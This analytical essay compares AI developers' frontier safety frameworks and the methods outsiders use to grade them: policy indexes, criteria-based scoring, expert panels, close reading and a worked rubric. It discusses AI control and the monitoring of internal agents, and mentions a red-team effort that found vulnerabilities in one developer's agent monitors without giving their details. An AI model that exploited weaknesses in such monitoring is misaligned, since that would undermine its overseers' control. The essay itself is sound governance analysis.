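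Leadership made the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, as usual, and OpenAI published a summary of the internal Safeguards Report behind the decision. OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, although the company had promised to take its review of the Hugging Face incident to that committee.

Outsiders could check Astra's hacking ability and resistance to jailbreaks fairly well, but they could check its conduct only briefly and in simulations. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when it works as an agent. No outside tester reported on the new internal controls or confirmed which training had stopped. One of the clearest warnings came on September 9, six days after the release, when OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish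 that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

### The missing revision and GPT-6.2

In August, Axios reported a rewrite of the framework. The new version had not appeared by early December, more than three months after the first Critical rating, so the April 2025 version was still in force.

On September 22, OpenAI introduced two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity and biology. They received the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, so the Critical rating did change how OpenAI protected Astra. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about dots, its always-on agents, which run on the model. The framework calls for a new assessment when a significant new feature makes the old one out of date, and always-on agents probably qualify.

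OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, is easier than Astra's card to compare with the framework. It presents the Preparedness assessment near the beginning instead of after the product safety results. It also separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each threshold from those it included only for information. Readers of Astra's card had to work out how much weight OpenAI gave a perfect but possibly contaminated ExploitBench score.

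The GPT-6.2 card also covers more of the danger from AI research. Astra's card had threat models for biological, chemical and cyber risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new card adds one for AI self-improvement. This is useful preparation, because the framework's own safeguards in that category are limited.

A system card describes what OpenAI did for one model and doesn't commit it to doing the same for the next. The revised framework could adopt the two aims of September 1 as the Critical standard for cybersecurity, with a minimum detection rate for the monitors and a limit on how much monitorability can be lost. OpenAI has run these safeguards on a Critical model for three months, so it should have the data to set both numbers.

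## Assessing a framework from outside

OpenAI published enough about Astra for outsiders to compare the company's conduct with its framework. For most models, outsiders have little besides the framework, so they mostly assess documents. They compare policies with one another, score them against a list of criteria, ask experts to grade them, or work out what each sentence obliges the company to do. Assessors using different methods can reach very different verdicts on the same clause.

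### Listing what the policies contain

METR compares the twelve published policies under nine headings, such as capability thresholds and accountability, and quotes what each company wrote. METR's own staff read the policies and did not grade them. In *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, METR notes that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance.

The comparison is most useful to someone drafting a framework, who can see how other companies worded a provision and which provisions some of them left out. It also shows that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks more than most companies do, while NVIDIA and Cohere cover domain-specific risks as well as catastrophes. But it doesn't show how strong a provision is, since a commitment that a company "may" pause would appear under the same heading as one that it "will" pause.

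### Scoring against a list of criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, when only four companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit.

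The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A commitment that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will". The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute individual scores.

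Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the researchers used an aspirational standard. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would still score 54%.

Measures against loss of control had the lowest median score among the ways of treating risk, at 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, mainly for the five claims it might make about a misaligned model. Scores for the review of decisions varied far more. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while the median for having such a post was 0%. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, while seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0%. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

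Small differences in the totals mean little. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but their published scores for the first three groups add up to the same number. Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%. A reader interested in human oversight will learn more from the individual criteria than from the ranking.

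The study also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. That version received the highest score but is no longer in force.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies as a whole, including their frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a survey. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

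| Company | Stelling and colleagues: total | Governance | Future of Life Institute: overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C+ | D+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C | D |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | – | – | – |
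| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | – | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F | F |

Two of these grades differ between the index's text and its table. OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table, and the best existential safety grade is C- in the text but D+ in the table. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The table's grades are all rounded down, so a C is consistent with the rest, but a difference of 0.02 in an average of opinions is too small to be meaningful.

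The existential safety domain assesses how well companies are prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One of its four indicators covers monitoring and control during internal use, the closest thing in the index to a grade for human oversight. If all the indicators in a domain counted equally, this one would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade, so a company could greatly improve its oversight with little effect on that grade.

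The reviewers found that no company had an explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute's researchers also found no company that had published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control. One reviewer criticized the companies' reliance on studying models' internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair for research tools and for alerts that nobody acts on, but weaker for a monitor that can block an action before it happens.

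The evidence given to the reviewers on internal monitoring varied widely. OpenAI had described a system that reads the whole record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning. The researchers found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai hadn't published one either, but it said in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs live. The institute could not verify Z.ai's account, but it is more specific than Google DeepMind's promise to consider high-risk internal use when it assesses models that reach its stealth level.

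The survey comes before the grades and is the companies' main opportunity to put their own case. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The previous edition also had five participants, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called "a win for transparency". Graders could learn more from the companies by also inviting each one to reply to its grade and printing the reply beside it.

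Answering candidly can count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing takes place relative to internal use, and it indicated that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute reasonably recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. But companies that didn't disclose their timing escaped this criticism, and some of them may test even later. A grader should treat a refusal to answer as at least as bad as an unwelcome answer.

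The index also reflects its publisher's views. Its ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could oversee its models well and still oppose such a ban.

### Companies beyond the three leaders

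The second version of Meta's framework, of April 2026, is both more detailed and less strict than the first. It adds loss of control as a risk and commits Meta to regular assessments of the danger from internal use. But it also replaces "Stop" at the Critical level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the High level with an instruction to deploy with mitigations. The index's reviewers criticized these looser requirements, although Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in the same edition.

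xAI has the opposite problem to companies whose thresholds are vague. It publishes numerical thresholds for some risks, but the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. Its framework earned a D, only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without having published a framework.

Microsoft and Amazon appear only in the SaferAI study. Only Microsoft named senior executives who own the risks, and it gave the fullest public account of how its framework fits into the rest of its management. Amazon scored highest for protecting model weights, at 74%, with nearly three pages of security measures, including the encryption standards.

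None of the three Chinese companies in the index has a public framework. All three signed a set of Chinese industry commitments on AI safety, which one reviewer called "generic". Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had separately promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge these companies by Western habits of disclosure. Stelling and colleagues left the three companies out because they had no frameworks to score. That is reasonable for a study of frameworks, but it means that Cohere, which published one, is at the bottom of a table that omits DeepSeek.

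### Working out what a text obliges a company to do

Coggins and colleagues examined OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sentence by sentence. The six researchers classified the provisions themselves, without a panel, using a method that social scientists developed to study how objects encourage or prevent particular uses. They asked whether each provision allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action. They also compared the risks OpenAI tests for with a catalogue of 24 categories from the research literature.

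An outside analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. The framework also allows the chief executive to overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group. A policy can therefore use the word "require" without giving anyone the power to enforce the requirement.

However, the headline finding that the framework makes no demands is less informative than it sounds. One reason the researchers give is that the framework is physically just a PDF file. By that test no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strictly worded, so the method couldn't distinguish a strong policy from a weak one. They also apply the test unevenly, since they classify the rule that advisers can't block leadership's decisions as a refusal, although the same reasoning would rule out refusals too. It would be clearer to ask separately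 whether the text uses the word "must" and who could enforce it.

Two careful readings of the clause on the powers of OpenAI's board and its safety committee differed widely. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% because it describes a committee with real powers, while Coggins and colleagues classified it as only a request because nothing requires the board to use those powers. Both readings are accurate. OpenAI could satisfy both by requiring the committee to review every release of a model rated High or Critical.

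Coggins and colleagues also argue that the committee lacks independence because the chief executive helps lead it. Their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which doesn't establish who sat on it when they wrote in September 2025. Readers may want to check the current membership before repeating the point.

Close reading is most revealing when it compares successive versions of the same policy. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" put development or deployment on hold in some circumstances. In version 2.0 of its framework, a response plan "may involve" doing so, and the Future of Life Institute found no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1. Version 2.0 also gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI progress, but version 3.0 removed that figure. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI made similar changes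 between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in many places and removing a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards.

Comparing versions of a framework takes a few hours and leaves little room for dispute about what changed, but it can't show why. A company that drops a commitment may have weakened its practice or only stopped promising it. That is a good reason to require a changelog with reasons, as Anthropic provides.

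### Scoring one commitment

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs. It is a good example to practice on because readers disagree about how binding it is. The institute's evidence sheet records it as something Anthropic has promised to achieve, but Anthropic doesn't treat its safety goals as hard commitments.

A simple rubric asks whether a commitment has a trigger, a measurable standard, a named decision-maker, outside verification and a consequence for breach. Each earns 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clear. Two competent graders might score the logging goal like this:

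| Test | Strict grader | Generous grader | Grounds for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2 | 2 | Anthropic must pursue the goal once it reaches its AI research threshold, which it declared met in November 2026 |
| Measurable standard | 0 | 1 | An auditor could check "all", but "critical" leaves room to exclude things |
| Named decision-maker | 0 | 1 | The goal names nobody, but two executives approve the Risk Report that has to cover missed goals |
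| Outside verification | 0 | 1 | Nobody outside has to inspect the logs, but an outside reviewer of a Risk Report might ask about them |
| Consequence for breach | 0 | 1 | Missing the goal delays nothing, but Anthropic has to report that it missed it |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 6 | |

One grader's total is three times the other's, although neither has misread anything. They disagree mainly about whether to score the goal by itself or together with the rest of the policy. A rubric can settle this in advance by giving credit for another clause only if that clause always applies to the commitment. Under that rule, the duty to report missed goals and the executives' approval of the report would count, but the outside review would not, because it is compulsory only under certain conditions. The strict grader would then give a 4 and the generous one a 5, and they would disagree only about the word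 "critical".

A total score can mislead even when graders agree on it, because a high score for the trigger can offset a low score for a standard that nobody can measure. Graders should therefore publish the five scores separately. They should also score independently before conferring, and publish both sets so that readers can see which judgments are firm.

The rubric is also useful for drafting. A version of the goal that earned full marks might read as follows:

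- Within 60 days of declaring the threshold met, the company logs every change to training data, training code and model permissions, and AI searches each entry within a day.
- The head of security decides whether the system meets this standard and signs a statement every month.
- Every quarter, an outside auditor picks 200 changes at random and looks for them in the logs.
- If any are missing, the company starts no new frontier training run until the auditor has repeated the check successfully.

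If the auditor finds all 200 sampled changes in the logs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the logs miss no more than about 1.5% of changes. The auditor would have to draw the sample from a separate record, such as the history that programmers' tools keep automatically, because a sample drawn from the logs would never include a change missing from them.

### Good documents and good conduct

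Every method that scores text rewards a company for writing more of it. Amazon's three pages on security may describe excellent protection, but they earned their score by being specific. A company with equally good security could score badly because it doesn't want to reveal its defenses to attackers. Naver got 90% for saying how often it will test its models, although METR found no capability threshold in its policy for those tests to trigger. Even a sensible criterion can give credit for a provision that has no effect in its context.

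Companies can also write their frameworks to score well on a rubric. The SaferAI study suggests an improvement for every score, so a company could copy its competitors' best clauses and score three times the median without changing anything its engineers do. METR (2025) has published an illustrative framework whose headings follow the European code of practice, including the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". Such templates help companies equally, whether or not they sincerely want to write a good policy.

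SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third overall in SaferAI's study and second on governance. The researchers disclose SaferAI's role, and nothing suggests that they favored G42. The framework may have scored well simply because advice from people who know the criteria produces a better document. But the result shows how much of a score can depend on knowing what the graders look for. Someone else should have scored that framework.

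A developer can have a good framework and still act poorly. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the month after the release, dropped those thresholds. Anthropic, whose framework is rated best in both assessments, left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months.

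A developer's practices can also change while its framework stays the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not changed since April 2025, so a grader who read only that text would have given it the same score in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and in November, when OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier models in research and internal use. The score would have reflected neither the failure nor the improvement. The index looks beyond frameworks, but it was little more informative here. Its evidence ended on June 3, and it correctly reported that OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents, but the break-in came from evaluations that this monitoring didn't cover.

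Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it works. They also argue that vague phrases like "as appropriate" are useful if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn how to manage new risks, because they let it adapt, but that they defeat the purpose of a framework meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They find that current frameworks are better suited to learning. California has nevertheless chosen accountability by making companies' frameworks enforceable, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Because a vague promise is harder to violate, the law could encourage the vague wording that graders mark down.

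### Evidence that would correct the scores

The most direct evidence comes from attacking the safeguards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and had discovered several novel vulnerabilities. Nobody could have found them by reading Anthropic's policy. The finding doesn't mean that Anthropic's monitoring is worse than that of companies that have never allowed such a test. A grader should therefore give credit for permitting the attack, and judge separately how many weaknesses the tester found and how quickly the company fixed them.

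An assessor could also use ordinary records to check human oversight, by asking for a random sample of serious alerts with the times when the monitor raised each one, a person responded and the work stopped. To check how decisions are reviewed, the assessor could ask how often leadership went against its advisers and what happened afterwards. The companies could release this information without exposing the details of their defenses.

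The index already includes evidence of how companies treat critics. Reviewers considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which they would not have learned about from the policy. News reports and court records can provide such evidence even when a company won't cooperate, though they cover dramatic cases more often than routine ones.

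An assessor who obtains evidence of how well oversight works in practice should score it separately from the framework's text. Suppose a framework earns 80% for its wording and the company's monitors catch 40% of staged violations. Averaging the two to 60% would hide the fact that the company needs better monitors rather than a better document. If nobody has tested the monitors, the assessor should record the result as "unknown". A zero would imply that the monitors had failed a test, and omitting the result would let readers mistake good wording for good conduct.

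The assessor must also choose the sample. A company that picks which alerts, incidents and employees an outsider sees can make weak oversight look strong, even if everything it shows is accurate. The right to publish is equally important, but no framework guaranteed it at the time of the SaferAI study. Apollo has since negotiated some protection for its findings at OpenAI, as METR has at Anthropic, but those terms are in individual agreements. If the frameworks included them, the next assessor would not have to negotiate them again.
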